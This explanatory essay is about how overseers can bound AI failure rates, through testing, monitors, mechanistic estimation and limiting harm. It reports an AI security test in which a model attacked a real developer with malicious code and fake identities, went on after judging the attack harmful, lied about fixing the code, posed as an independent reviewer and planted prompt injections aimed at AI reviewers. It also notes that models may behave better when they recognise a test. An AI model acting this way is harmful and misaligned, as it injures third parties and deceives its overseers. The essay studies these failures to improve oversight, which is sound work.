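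A thought experiment Yudkowsky described in 2008 shows how someone can be confident of a result without being able to predict the moves that lead to it. Suppose a weak player gives well-calibrated probabilities to a champion's possible moves in each position, and a machine picks moves at random with those same probabilities. The weak player's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but the champion will nearly always win, while the machine will soon blunder. The weak player expects the champion to win because the champion chooses each move for its effect on the result.

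An overseer can use this kind of reasoning to approve a system without approving each of its decisions. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that an agent building a more intelligent successor must reason this way too, because if it could work out each of the successor's actions beforehand, it would not need the successor.

The forecast depends on knowing what the system is trying to do. A chess engine designed to lose could use the same skill to lose efficiently. Suppose a system achieves its aim 99 per cent of the time, and the overseer is 90 per cent confident that this aim is the intended one. The overseer should then expect the intended result with about 89 per cent probability, and skilled pursuit of something else with about 10 per cent. A more capable system could raise the probability of the intended result only to 90 per cent.

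Chess also has rules that limit what a player may do to win, whereas an agent with internet access has no list of legal moves. The overseer may correctly predict that the agent will complete its task and still not know what else it will do along the way.

### Testing by running

Running the system many times provides evidence that does not depend on assumptions about its aims. Suppose an overseer picks 3,000 tasks at random from those the system will face in use, and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

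(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰,

which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The overseer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than that. In general, n clean runs give a limit of about 3/n. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still cause about 1,000 failures in a million uses, and it would take about three million clean runs to lower the limit to one in a million.

The overseer needs more runs without a failure when a failure could do more harm. Yao borrows a rule from risk analysis, under which the acceptable frequency of an accident falls at least in proportion to the number of deaths it would cause. If a new system could do ten times as much damage as the old one, the overseer needs at least ten times as many such runs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues for the same reason that a benchmark score of 99.9 per cent is less informative than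 the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed.

Choosing the tests at random weakens Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about checkers. The system in his proof behaves well only on the inputs that the checker will examine, which its designer knows in advance. If the overseer instead picks the inputs at random after the system is fixed, a system that misbehaves on 1 per cent of inputs has less than a one in ten trillion chance of passing 3,000 tests, but one that misbehaves on one input in a billion will still almost certainly pass. Freivalds' check of a matrix product likewise requires the claimed product to be fixed before the random choice is made.

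The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested. Such a result supports an upper limit on the failure rate only in situations like those tested, and it is weaker evidence if models can recognise a test. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, which suggests that awareness of a test can make a model look safer than it is.

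An overseer can also test a monitor, a program that checks each action before the system carries it out and either allows or blocks it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives a guarantee for tasks of at most H steps. If the monitor allows a violation with probability at most δ/H at each step, the probability that a task includes an unsafe action is at most δ. For a limit of 1 per cent and tasks of 100 steps, the monitor may miss at most one violation in 10,000. The paper's method needs about 10,000 examples of violations to set the monitor this strictly. The guarantee assumes that the violations the monitor meets in use resemble those examples.

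The same paper shows that records of unmonitored runs may not reveal how a system will respond to a monitor. Two systems can behave identically until an action is blocked, after which one continues harmlessly and the other sometimes attempts another violation. No amount of data from unblocked runs can distinguish them, so the overseer has to test the system with the monitor in place.

### Estimating from the weights

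The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is looking for a way to estimate how often a network will do something without waiting for it to happen. It calls this mechanistic estimation, because the estimate comes from the network's structure. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit receives a number z that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An overseer can calculate the unit's average output, σ/√(2π) or about 0.4σ, in one line of arithmetic without running it. The overseer can also calculate from the curve that z exceeds 5σ about three times in ten million. Seeing this happen once by sampling would take over three million runs on average.

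In a deep network, the inputs to later layers depend on one another in complicated ways and no longer follow a bell curve. The estimator therefore has to carry an approximate description of these inputs from layer to layer, and errors can build up.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular next token when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The models had one, two or four layers, and each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model. If a token's probability is one in ten million, 65,000 ordinary samples would not include the token more than 99 per cent of the time.

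Importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then correct for having favoured them. Other methods fit a simple distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolate to the rare cases. Both groups did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that come close to causing the failure, so it would not help with a model that misbehaves only when it sees a digital signature that no tester can forge. An estimate from the model's weights might reveal this possibility without producing the signature, which is one reason ARC continues to work on such methods.

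ARC has since shown that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling in a simple setting. *Estimating the Expected Output of Wide Random MLPs More Efficiently than Sampling* (2026) studies plain layered networks with random weights. When the networks are wide enough, its method reaches a given accuracy with much less computation than sampling, and it does particularly well on rare events.

Training gives a network structure that a random one lacks, and this makes the problem harder. In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, as a challenge. One of them has only 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. At the time, ARC could not estimate that network's accuracy as well by analysing its structure as by running it on sampled inputs. The models that most need oversight have billions of parameters or more, so for now an overseer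 has to rely mainly on running them.

### Asking the model

An overseer can also ask a language model what it would do, or whether some action would be wrong. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much a model's answers can differ from its actions.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated corporate networks in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to measure what they could do. In ten runs, models took unauthorised actions. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's developer to accept it. At one point the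 model wrote in its reasoning that the website hosting the project was probably real, but it still treated the developer as part of the exercise.

AISI replayed the situation with changes for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it published in October. In some replays, the researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attacks did not become less frequent, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when the researchers asked the model whether going ahead would cause harm, it often said yes but continued the attack anyway.

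The question was still informative because it showed that the model could recognise the harm. But a stated judgement predicts conduct only if the model also uses that judgement when deciding what to do. During the attacks, the model almost never considered in its reasoning whether its actions were harmful, and it often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. According to Punto Informatico, AISI also pointed out that if a model reasons from a false belief, its harmful actions can look innocent to a monitor that reads the reasoning.

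Replays are also an efficient way to sample rare failures. Anthropic restarted several models from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of its runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. These are failure rates once a dangerous situation has arisen. If such a situation came up in one task in a thousand, the overall rate for Mythos 5 would be about 0.08 per cent, and an overseer who ran only ordinary tasks would need thousands of runs to estimate it. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so their lower attack rates may not carry over fully to real use.

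Large searches of past records have a similar weakness. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search for cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found only the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. All four happened because an evaluation partner's setup mistakenly gave the model an internet connection. A transcript can contain a web address the model could not reach, so four in 9.2 million is not the failure rate of a model with internet access.

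### Keeping failures small

None of these methods can show that a system will never fail, so an overseer also has to limit the harm from failures. One way is to expand use in stages. After n uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so another n uses should cause at most about three failures on average. An overseer who starts with 3,000 clean tests and doubles the total each time passes a million uses in nine steps, and can stop at the first failure. Going straight from 3,000 tests to a million uses could cause about 1,000 failures. Staging works only if the overseer notices failures as they happen, and it is not enough if even three failures would be a disaster.

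Limits on steps, time and spending also make monitoring easier. Under the guarantee in *What Can Be Enforced?*, cutting a task from 100 steps to ten lets the monitor miss one violation in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000 for the same overall risk. Something outside the system, like the external counter, should enforce these limits so that they hold whatever the system tries to do.

Whether people can undo a failure matters even more. Suppose each completed task is worth 1, one task in a thousand fails, and each failure loses 5,000. The overseer then loses about 4 per task on average. If a backup reduces the loss from each failure to 50, the overseer instead gains about 0.95 per task, even though the system fails just as often.

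Someone has to review an irreversible action before it takes effect. In the AISI incident, an alert about a connection through the anonymising network Tor led the institute to stop the tests within about an hour, but by then the agent had contacted real people. The attack failed because the developer looked at the code and rejected it. AISI now plans to monitor its tests as they run and to control network access more finely.

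The reviewer can't rely on what the system says about its own work. When another user reported the code as malicious, the agent claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake but secretly added a new version of the attack. It also used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, and hid instructions in its submission to hijack any AI assistant reviewing it. A reviewer therefore has to check each new version in full and know who else is vouching for it. An AI reviewer should run without the power to act on anything it reads.
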